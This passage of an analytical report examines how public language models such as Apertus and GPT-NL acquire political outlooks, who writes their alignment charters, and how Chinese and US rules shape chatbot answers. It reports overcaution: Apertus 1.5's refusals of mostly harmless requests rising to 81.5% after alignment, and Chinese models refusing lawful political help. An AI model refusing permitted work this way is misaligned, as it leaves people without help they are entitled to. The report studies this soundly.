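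Chance could also produce a difference of 3 points. To address this problem when comparing models trained with and without written reasoning, the Apertus team repeated its main training runs with three random seeds. The same precaution would work here, because if copies trained on the same official text differ from one another by 4 points, an average difference of 3 is weak evidence of a real effect. Researchers should also end the training of both copies with the same ordinary text, so that the official text doesn't seem more influential than it is just because it came last.

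If two copies of a model with different outlooks learned from their own answers, as the smaller Apertus 1.5 did, their post-training would not be identical, even with the same instructions and judge. Researchers could avoid this by using a fixed set of preference pairs. A second run with self-generated answers would show whether the usual procedure preserves more of the effect or less.

The measure of S has to work for both base models and assistants. Items like those in *Polar* would suit both if researchers rewrote them for the country concerned. To detect an institutional framing after post-training, researchers could add open questions and use raters who don't know which copy wrote each answer. They should count refusals separately. In the smaller Apertus 1.5, the refusal rate on a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 3.6% after fine-tuning to 81.5% after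 alignment. A similar rise on political questions could make an outlook seem to disappear when the model had only stopped answering.

Apertus's developers have already published most of what the test requires: the base models, copies saved after the main training stages, the training code, the fine-tuning examples and a set of preference pairs. Without training anything, researchers could give the smaller model a political test after each stage and see when a leaning appears. But they couldn't tell whether official text caused it, because there is no otherwise identical Apertus trained without such text.

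Training that second model from scratch would be expensive, as pretraining Apertus 1.0 used roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Removing all the official text from the web data would also be difficult because other sites copy it, as in the Chinese case.

Continuing to train existing models takes far less computing than training new ones. The smaller Apertus 1.5 processed about 5,000 tokens per second on each chip. GPT-NL's public corpus contains roughly 24 billion tokens of official Dutch text, which would take about 1,300 chip-hours at that speed. Training six copies, three on each kind of text, would take about 8,000 chip-hours before post-training. The continued pretraining that turned the smaller Apertus 1.0 into version 1.5 took about 225,000 chip-hours.

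Dutch official text would be a better choice for a first test than Swiss official text because it competes with less other text in its language. Apertus 1.0 would also be a cleaner starting point than 1.5, whose audio training data leans toward parliamentary and political speech. The main gap is in the ordinary text needed for comparison. Newspapers would be best, but the Dutch publishers' archives are not in the public corpus, so GPT-NL's developers are best placed to run that version of the test.

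## Who writes the alignment targets in public projects

Developers can give a model an outlook by accident when they choose its training text, but people write an alignment target on purpose. In a public project, the people who write it spend public money and usually claim to act for a whole population, so it matters who gave them the task and who can overrule them.

*Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) lists untrustworthy practices in the AI industry, including letting a few people decide behind closed doors how models behave. Schlag is one of the three leaders of Apertus. The Apertus team published its alignment target, the Swiss AI Charter, in full, but only a few people wrote it.

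### How the Swiss AI Charter came about

The Apertus team had a model judge answers by written principles, a method called Constitutional AI that Anthropic introduced in 2022. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than the opaque choices of hired raters.

Researchers on the Apertus project drafted the principles themselves. In the technical report on Apertus 1.0, EPFL and its partners describe drawing on Swiss constitutional values, including neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity. Version 1.0 of the charter, from August 2025, is a little over two pages long and has 68 numbered clauses in 11 articles. None of the clauses cites an article of the Swiss constitution, so readers can't check which constitutional value a clause comes from.

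Much of the text would suit an assistant from any country. Under the first clause, every response should be "helpful, harmless, and honest", a formula from a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers. Other clauses cover evidence, clear language, and when to refer users to a doctor or lawyer.

The drafters had to choose among traditions for the more Swiss parts of the charter. Switzerland's constitution protects the powers of the cantons, and its politics rewards compromise. But 100,000 citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment, and majorities of both voters and cantons can then pass it against the wishes of government and parliament. A different team might have drawn from this a respect for bold majority decisions. The Apertus team names direct democracy among the traditions behind the charter, yet the charter's clauses favour consensus and gradual change.

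### Clauses that take a position

Several clauses would affect political answers if a model followed them closely.

| Clause | Wording | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | "a presumption against actions leading to irreversible consequences" | Supporters of a step that is hard to undo, such as dismantling a nuclear plant |
| 7.1 | "building consensus rather than promoting winner-take-all outcomes" | A majority that wants to use its votes |
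| 7.5 | "prefer local and decentralized solutions" | Supporters of one national rule |
| 7.6 | "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts" | Anyone who thinks a problem is urgent |
| 9.1 | Evaluate impacts "across multiple generations" | People who put present needs first |

Long-term orientation becomes controversial when a policy helps one generation at another's expense. Under clause 9.4, the model should reject solutions that merely move a problem to other times, places or populations. A climate campaigner or an opponent of public debt could cite that clause, but it would be less useful to someone who wants higher pensions now, paid for by later contributors. The article doesn't match any one party's programme, but voters disagree about how much weight future people's interests deserve.

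Clause 7.6 comes close to a mild preference for the status quo, because it puts the burden on whoever wants rapid change. In the imaginary country without a minimum wage, clauses 7.1, 7.5 and 7.6 together point toward agreements between unions and employers, or perhaps a cautious local trial. The party that would leave pay to negotiation would like that answer, but many of the 60% who want a national minimum wage would not.

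Clause 5.5 of the charter favours the "least invasive option that still achieves essential objectives", which resembles the proportionality test that courts apply to government measures. The Apertus team kept its collection of Swiss court decisions out of pretraining for neutrality, then wrote similar reasoning into the alignment target. If Apertus's answer to a question about rent caps focused on whether a cap is proportionate, the charter would be at least as plausible a cause as any legal text from the web.

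Clause 3.7, however, warns against taking sides too soon, and 7.4 calls for separating facts from advocacy. A judge model that emphasised these two would prefer an even-handed answer on the minimum wage, while one that emphasised 7.5 would prefer an answer that leans toward local solutions. The charter offers only general advice for resolving these conflicts, such as explaining the trade-off openly, so the result depends on how the judge model weighs the clauses.

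### What the survey can show

The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Participants read the articles one at a time, in random order, and rated how far chatbots should follow each one, from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not".

EPFL and its partners report average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral and unsure answers. The 11 rates in their table average 96.4%, and with neutral answers included, about 91% were favourable. The table's percentages fit about 185 answers per question better than 163, which is 88% of 185. About 88% of respondents passed an attention check, so the table may include people who failed it. These discrepancies don't change the general picture of high agreement.

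| Article | "Always/definitely yes" | Neutral or unsure | Agreement without neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Preventing Harm | 91.3% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 2. Knowledge and Reasoning Standards | 87.1% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| 5. Resolving Value Conflicts | 67.6% | 5.9% | 97.5% |
| 6. Professional Competence Boundaries | 61.8% | 6.0% | 92.6% |
| 7. Collective Decision-Making | 61.0% | 7.6% | 94.9% |
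| 9. Long-term Orientation and Sustainability | 59.5% | 9.7% | 93.6% |

The team concludes that the charter captures shared Swiss values, but the survey supports only the weaker claim that few respondents objected to the principles as general statements. People who sign up for online or university laboratory studies are also not a random sample of the country.

The survey has further problems as evidence of consent. It presented each article as a "hypothetical principle" for a chatbot "like ChatGPT" and did not mention a publicly funded Swiss model. Participants also had to judge each article as a whole. Article 7 combines eight clauses, so a resident who wanted neutral information but also rapid action on the climate could give only one answer for both.

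The survey also didn't offer a rival charter. Some of the same people might also have agreed that a chatbot should support bold action on urgent problems, and agreement with both principles would have revealed very little about what they wanted. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers showed 51 people two constitutions in random order and asked which they would prefer for themselves and which for governing AI for the US population. Another 50 people rated individual principles from both.

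Sample answers would have been even more revealing, because two people who both want a model to present information neutrally can still disagree about which of two answers on rents does so.

One survey task did force a choice by asking participants to rank the 11 articles by importance. They put Knowledge and Reasoning Standards clearly first and ranked Preventing Harm and Human Agency highly. They ranked Collective Decision-Making, Long-term Orientation and Resolving Value Conflicts relatively low. These three articles contain the most contestable political clauses, so residents gave the least priority to the part of the charter where a public mandate matters most. The team did not pass these priorities on to the judge model, whose instructions contained the full charter without weights.

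### Whether the charter has been opened to others

The team presented the charter as open to revision. In the technical report, it announced a "democratized process" in which other institutions, communities and stakeholders would help refine the principles, and in the charter's preamble it promised "participatory refinement".

More than a year later, there is no public sign that outsiders have rewritten any of the charter. In May 2026, Schlag's slides still described it as "our current view" of how AI models ought to behave. Before the summer release, Martin Jaggi, another of the project's leaders, told the Swiss IT company ti&m that commercial providers should not decide AI's values on their own, and that AI should reflect "broader segments of the population". Jaggi called for a public discussion and hoped that Apertus would help bring it about.

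When Apertus 1.5 came out in July, Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) introduced the name Apertus Charter and reported that the model follows the charter more closely. Neither that announcement nor the one from CSCS mentions public drafting. CSCS quotes Jaggi as saying that the new version incorporates feedback from the first, but the improvements CSCS describes are abilities such as understanding images and using tools.

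Users may also gain more influence through their feedback. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. Such feedback can reveal answers that many people find slanted. The team still decides whether those answers are faults, and users who complain may differ from those who don't.

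Public descriptions can also suggest more human supervision than there is. Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, the director of a partner institute, explains in *Apertus* (2025), a news item from the university in Lugano (USI), that the project checks which responses fit the principles of Swiss democracy. AI models did this checking, and according to Schlag's slides, the team trained the model's behaviour "without direct human feedback".

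### Who decides in GPT-NL

GPT-NL has a more elaborate institutional structure but a less explicit target for political answers. In *GPT-NL: Towards a Public Interest Large Language Model*, TNO researchers Barbereau and Dom (2024) name the EU's Guidelines for Trustworthy AI as the formal standard. Those guidelines cover matters such as privacy, transparency and human oversight, but don't settle how to answer a question about rents. The standard used in practice is probably implicit in the example answers the team chose for fine-tuning.

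Barbereau and Dom see the division of roles among the three partners as a form of checks and balances. TNO contributes expertise on privacy and social harms, SURF provides the supercomputer and links to universities, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute offers a first practical use. But all three share an interest in the project's success, so these checks probably catch technical and legal mistakes better than they catch a shared outlook.

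The interior ministry has influence through funding and testing. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the ministry pays for three of the first five pilots, while TNO and the forensic institute run the other two. One pilot tests the model in Gem, a virtual assistant that nearly 30 municipalities use. Gem handled close to 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another pilot uses the model to help civil servants write letters in plain language. For each pilot, a TNO team installs the model, tests it for three to six months and adapts it to the task.

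The first users to report problems are therefore public bodies. They will notice an answer that misstates benefit rules or a letter that an applicant can't understand. They have less reason to notice that a letter presents the authority's decision as the only reasonable one, since officials may think that is what the letter is for. Recipients would be better placed to object, but in the pilots it is officials who use the model. Gem is the exception because residents use it directly.

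Data suppliers have a say through the Content Board. Its members have an obvious interest in licences and payment, and publishers could also raise concerns there about how the model treats journalism. A supplier's strongest threat is to withdraw its text, but this takes effect slowly. According to Computer Weekly, the team can't retrain the model on demand, so a supplier that leaves is still paid until a new version comes out. If a publisher left in protest at the model's politics, its archive could still be in use a year later.

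Barbereau and Dom call the project's design deliberative and participatory, citing the consortium and the voluntary supply of data. Supplying text is a form of participation, but it gives nobody a vote on how the model should answer. They also expected the project to avoid bias because its data would represent Dutch society. The finished corpus gives little support to that expectation, since it contains a large share of council papers and almost no forum text. The experts the project team consulted in 2024 advised on representation but had no power to decide.

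An organisation that receives the model's weights can change its own copy. The forensic institute, for example, is fine-tuning its copy on forensic data. But the weights are available only on request, and users pay toward the running costs. The project has published no procedure for a resident, a campaign group or an opposition party to change the shared model's answers.

Apertus gives outsiders more freedom, since anyone may download, retrain and redistribute it. A political party, for example, could build its own version. But this openness makes it easier to switch to another version than to influence the official one, so it doesn't help a resident whose canton runs the official version. Few residents have the skill or hardware to train a model in any case.

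### Citizens as drafters and scorers

In 2023, Anthropic gave the public a larger part in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment it ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution of 75 principles, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than the other, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes its overall performance as equivalent or even superior.

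This is evidence against the fear that public drafting ruins a model. It also shows that a company's researchers and the public can produce quite different lists. The Swiss survey could not have shown this because its participants wrote nothing.

The experiment's organisers kept statements that appealed across groups of opinion and dropped those that divided those groups, such as statements on whether to put the common good above individual liberty. Most participants could accept the resulting list, but it contained little guidance on the questions that parties disagree on.

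Anthropic also kept control of its product by choosing the method, editing the statements and deciding what to do with the result. For Claude 3, released in 2024, the company adopted one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

South Korea has brought citizens in at a later stage, with a citizen panel helping to score the models in its national programme in August 2026. People who score a finished model can react to its behaviour instead of to abstract principles, and a poor score can have consequences for its developer. But they choose among models that others have designed. If every model had the same slant, scoring would not remove it unless the panel could also tell the developers what to change.

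### A charter that records disagreement

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose a way to keep disagreements in the text, using Denmark as their example. Citizens could propose or challenge provisions at any time, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide on them. It would give each provision one of three labels:

- **Settled:** the committee agrees on the wording without serious objection.
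- **Contested:** disagreement persists, so the text contains a main version and at least one minority version of equal standing, with a record of who supports each.
- **Underdetermined:** the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the law differs between the places where people use the model.

A disagreement would count as contested only if it survived informed discussion, belonged to a group rather than a few individuals, and concerned values rather than facts. The disagreement over Clause 7.6 of the Swiss charter would probably qualify. The main version could keep the preference for gradual steps, and a minority version could have the model treat rapid reform as equally reasonable. Developers could then have the model present both positions, use the main one by default, or refer the user to a person.

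An auditor could also use the record to see whether one group keeps losing. If people who favour national solutions were in the minority at every revision, the auditor could ask whether the committee was biased against them. A charter that contains only the winning text, like the Swiss one, provides no such evidence.

Beltoft and colleagues tested whether saboteurs could take over the process, using a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. In the basic version, developers held half the seats and a random draw of citizens filled the rest. Honest members voted for a harmful proposal 15% of the time, by mistake, and bad actors voted for it 95% of the time. With m bad actors on the committee, the expected number of votes for a harmful proposal is

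votes = 0.15 · (50 − m) + 0.95 · m.

A proposal needed 25 votes, so a harmful one had roughly an even chance of passing once there were 22 bad actors. The process reliably withstood attempts to insert harmful provisions until more than 55% of all citizens were bad actors. It withstood large numbers of false objections until they exceeded 80%, though the objections caused long delays.

When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the process survived even if every citizen was a bad actor. The researchers assumed that all developers were honest, and citizens held at most 13 seats, so there could never be 22 bad votes. Because the result follows from these assumptions, it can't show that developers deserve the seats. The simulation also gave every provision a hidden label as harmful or harmless. A preference for gradual reform has no such label, so the simulation tests for sabotage and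 doesn't show how the committee would handle an honest political dispute.

The committee fell behind even when everyone was honest. It could consider 20 items a round, but citizens submitted 20 new proposals each round, plus objections. After 100 rounds, an average of 465 items were waiting and only 77% of the harmless proposals had been adopted. A public project that invites everyone to revise its charter would need staff and time to handle the submissions.

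### Experts, elected bodies or citizen panels

Experts can foresee how a principle will affect a model. An instruction to avoid harm can make a model refuse ordinary requests, as both Apertus 1.5 models did more often after alignment. People without technical knowledge would struggle to predict or repair that. But technical knowledge doesn't determine how to weigh a pension now against a lower debt in 2060. The Apertus team's volunteers, all from two universities, often disagreed about which questions were controversial.

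**Elected bodies** already make such trade-offs, and voters can remove them. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) argues that public AI is essential for steering the technology to benefit democracy. A parliament is the most obvious body to do that steering. The main weakness of parliamentary control is a conflict of interest, because a governing majority that set the target could shape how a public chatbot describes the majority's own record. The chatbot's deference to government would then be deliberate. Some governments do prescribe chatbots' answers by law.

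Public broadcasting offers a partial remedy. In 2014 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of the broadcaster ZDF. A parliament could fund a model without controlling its charter by setting up a similar board to oversee the charter.

Citizen panels can include people with no office to defend or model to promote, and give them time to hear evidence and compare sample answers. That makes panels better suited than a quick survey to deciding what counts as a fair answer. But nobody elected the members, and whoever selects them, writes the briefing and sets the agenda can influence the result. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that every procedure has this problem at the start, because the first organisers can't get their authority from a process that doesn't exist yet.

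Swiss political scientists also disagree about how much to expect from such panels. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, argues that they are not a way to restore trust, while Heimann (2026), in *In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens’ assemblies begins now*, thinks their most exciting phase is about to start. Revising a charter is a smaller task than restoring trust in politics, so Welp's objection carries less weight here. It would still apply if a project used a panel mainly to make an unpopular model look accepted.

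Different groups can write different parts of the target. Experts can reasonably draft the clauses on evidence, clear language and safety, as long as they publish them and test the effects. The contestable clauses in Articles 5, 7 and 9 need a stronger mandate. A randomly selected panel could write competing versions of these and judge sample answers. Parliament would set the panel's rules in advance, and the developers would publish a reason whenever they departed from the panel's advice.

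The argument for such a mandate is stronger for GPT-NL than for Apertus, as it is for the duty of impartiality. The municipal council should be accountable for the standard for an assistant like Gem, since residents can already hold the council responsible for what the municipality tells them.

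## Where governments prescribe a model's outlook by law

In Switzerland and the Netherlands, the teams that build the public models also decide how the models should answer political questions. China and the United States have written some of those decisions into binding rules, which mostly affect models built by companies. China regulates what chatbots may tell the public, while the United States regulates which models federal agencies may buy.

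### What Chinese law requires

The main regulation is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image, along with content that many other countries also restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism.

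The measures apply to any service offered to the public in mainland China, whoever built the model. They exempt universities, companies and public bodies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), cite official figures showing that 238 services completed this registration in 2024.

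A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, remove it, report it and correct the model through further training. The law therefore affects the model's parameters as well as the filters around it.

These rules were still in force in late 2026. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a September report by the state news agency Xinhua, describes them as part of the current framework. Regulators punish violations partly under the Cybersecurity Law, and Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that amendments in force since January 2026 expanded that law's enforcement. aisafetychina's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a comprehensive AI law as still only a proposal by legal scholars.

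### From official values to pass rates

The phrase "Core Socialist Values" is too vague to test a model against. The details are in a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but regulators use it to support registration and testing. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

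The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core values, nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest concern business practices, personal rights and unreliable answers. To meet the standard, a developer has to do the following:

1. **Choose sources.** The developer samples each source, such as a website, before and after collecting its text. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use the source.
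2. **Filter the text.** Staff then check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be acceptable. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% must be.
3. **Train for safety.** The developer treats safe answers as one of the main measures of quality during training. A reviewer has to approve every example that annotators label for this purpose.
4. **Test the answers.** The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks and updates them monthly. At least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must contain none of the 31 risks.
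5. **Test the refusals.** The developer needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the sampled questions in the first set and at most 5% in the second.
6. **Monitor the service.** Software checks what users type, and staff watch the quality and safety of the answers.

Under the standard, a model should answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so one that avoided these subjects altogether would fail. But its answers must not harm the national image, so the safest course is to describe the political system in terms that officials would accept. In practice, this comes close to requiring a viewpoint, even though the standard doesn't supply sample answers.

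The 90% pass rate applies to all the risks together, so it is less strict than it looks. If a developer wrote only the minimum number of questions about the core values, those questions would make up a fifth of the 2,000. A model could give unacceptable answers to about half of them and still pass, provided it made no other mistakes. The separate refusal test would catch some of these failures. Regulators also carry out their own audits, which focus on politically sensitive questions, according to Pan and Xu, who cite the Carnegie Endowment.

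Enforcement also covers much besides politics. In the 2026 campaign, authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and took action against over 49,000 accounts. Xinhua lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. But the regulator also reported that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data and answers.

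### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, mostly 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models weren't simply more cautious or less capable.

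The results for accuracy are less clear. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%. Some of the errors were fabrications. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

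In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models by asking for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the place names and the name of the government.

| Where the activity takes place | Refusals, four Chinese models | Refusals, four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
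| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Kimi offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests only to express an opinion. The gap remained when the requests supported the government (53.7% compared with 23.6%). This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors care more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests to express criticism without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four classified 95% of them as posing no risk of collective action. The models could therefore distinguish criticism from organising,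 but did not do so consistently when refusing requests.

Neither study can show that the law caused these results. The developers' training data, safety training and commercial aims also differ, and Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models in overall refusal rates on political and other harmful requests. The strongest evidence is the comparison between places, because it uses the same model and almost the same words.

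### What American agencies have to ask for

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that the model is a nonpartisan tool, and that developers don't "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

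The rule covers only political judgments that developers "intentionally" build in, so a developer whose model accidentally picked up a slant from left-leaning web text would not break it, although an agency could still object that the model was not a neutral tool. A developer may even build in a political judgment on purpose if it discloses that judgment. The order therefore depends partly on whether a slant was intended, which researchers often can't tell from a model's answers.

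The order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideological dogma. The Office of Management and Budget's later guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, dated 11 December 2025, restates the principle without that example. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists this requirement as in force. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

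Every vendor that offers a language model to an agency has to provide four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which usually covers training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, especially for a chatbot the public will use. It can request the system prompt, the types of answers the filters block, and the methods and results of tests for political bias. It can also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. A vendor selling a product built on Qwen might therefore have to tell an American agency what Alibaba did to satisfy Chinese regulators.

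Bias tests are among the optional requests in the OMB guidance, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates it by describing it as an instruction to measure and disclose political bias. The guidance contains no standard questions or pass rate. Each agency judges from the vendor's documents whether the model complies, and staff can report problems later. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* accordingly treats the guidance mainly as a set of disclosure duties.

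Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to an existing contract only where practicable, or before they extend it. Self-evaluation is a weakness because a vendor can choose a test that its model passes. Anthropic, for instance, reported a score of 94% for political even-handedness on an evaluation it designed, according to Fortune (2026).

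Supporters see the order as a limited use of the government's power as a customer. Under the order, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the government should hesitate to regulate private models but must not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is a reasonable defence of the general principle but a less convincing one of naming only DEI, since a neutral rule would apply equally to dogmas the administration supports. At the signing, Trump also urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, which goes well beyond purchasing.

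### How the two systems compare

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones | Language models that federal agencies buy, except for national security systems and free open-source models |
| **Viewpoint** | Requires official values and forbids content that threatens them | Requires neutrality and forbids partisan judgments that developers add deliberately without disclosure |
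| **Who tests** | Developers, with audits by regulators | Vendors, where an agency asks for results; agencies review the documents |
| **Cost of failure** | Warnings, orders to correct the model, suspension of the service, possible prosecution | Termination of the contract if the vendor refuses to fix the problem, plus the cost of removing the model |

A company that rejects the American terms can still sell its model to everyone except federal agencies, but one that rejects the Chinese terms can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the Chinese public. Chinese authorities can also block foreign services that don't comply. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a large vendor might adjust the model it sells to everyone rather than pay to maintain a separate one for government customers.

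Neither system focuses on state-built models. A Chinese ministry could use its own model internally without falling under the 2023 measures. The Office of Management and Budget tells American agencies to consider applying the principles to models they develop, and expects them to document how they trained and evaluated those models.

### Telling a required outlook from an absorbed one

If a Chinese model praises the country's legislature, its developer may have trained it to do so to satisfy regulators, or it may have learned the praise from state media, as Llama did in the experiment by Waight and colleagues. Several signs could help researchers tell which happened, but each has an alternative explanation.

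An outlook that developers add to comply with a rule should appear mainly after post-training, not in the base model. But Chinese rules also apply to pretraining text. They exclude any website with too much prohibited content, including its harmless pages, so a favourable outlook in the base model could also reflect the law. Censorship has a similar effect because it removes text from the web before developers collect it.

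Post-training can also spread the effects of a legal requirement to models that the law doesn't cover. Apertus learned partly from Qwen's answers and judgements, so it could in principle become reluctant to discuss a subject if a Chinese regulator had required Alibaba to restrict Qwen's answers on it. Nobody seems to have tested Apertus for such restrictions.

Ordinary web pages seldom refuse to discuss a subject, so a model's refusal usually points to a deliberate choice by its developer. The evidence for this is stronger if a filter outside the model blocks the answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a service that returned an error message when asked whether Taiwan is a country. But a refusal doesn't show which rule or concern led to it. The American models in the test by Liu and colleagues also refused far more requests about China than about other places. Chinese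 law is unlikely to be the reason, but their developers may have wanted to protect users from arrest.

A refusal could also come from general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests this by comparing models' responses to ordinary political claims with their responses to 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models complied almost as often with the critical claims as with the ordinary ones. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with the critical claims (83% versus 70%), so its refusals reflect broad caution rather than a restriction specific to China.

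A lack of refusals is weak evidence that a model is neutral. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared three generations of one model family and found that refusals fell from 25% to zero while answers became more slanted toward the Communist Party's account. Slanted answers are harder than refusals to attribute to a rule, because they could also come from another source. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that process images. Measurements of evasion may also depend on the rater, since Frank found that AI judges detected political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did.

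It helps to check whether a model has learned the facts it leaves out. When Frank altered four models so that they no longer treated political subjects as sensitive, three gave accurate answers, so their training had changed only how they used the facts. The fourth invented events. An invented answer doesn't show that anyone trained a model to deceive if the model lacks the facts, as it might after training on a censored web.

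A slant absorbed from Chinese text should be strongest in Chinese, but a rule should affect every language the service supports, because the Chinese standard requires tests in all of them. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On the Taiwan questions in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages, and DeepSeek's written reasoning mentioned a need to convey the One China principle accurately. Both results are easier to explain by deliberate training than by text alone.

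The Chinese models tested by Liu and colleagues refused requests about China more often than requests about a foreign country, by about 62 percentage points in English but only about 20 in Chinese. The gap was smaller in Chinese partly because the models evaded more questions without refusing outright, in 23% of political answers compared with 2% in English. A difference between the languages remained even when the researchers counted evasions as refusals. Developers may also concentrate their safety training on one language, so an outlook required by law can vary between languages, just as an absorbed one does.

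If a model's answers change when a rule takes effect, the rule is more likely to be the cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study that predates the 2023 measures, refused to answer much less often than the others. But it was also developed in academic research, which could explain the difference.

Researchers could test the effect of the American order by comparing the version of a model sold to agencies with the version sold to everyone else. If both came from the same base model, the pretraining text could not explain a difference in their political answers. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would find no difference if the vendor had changed both versions in the same way.
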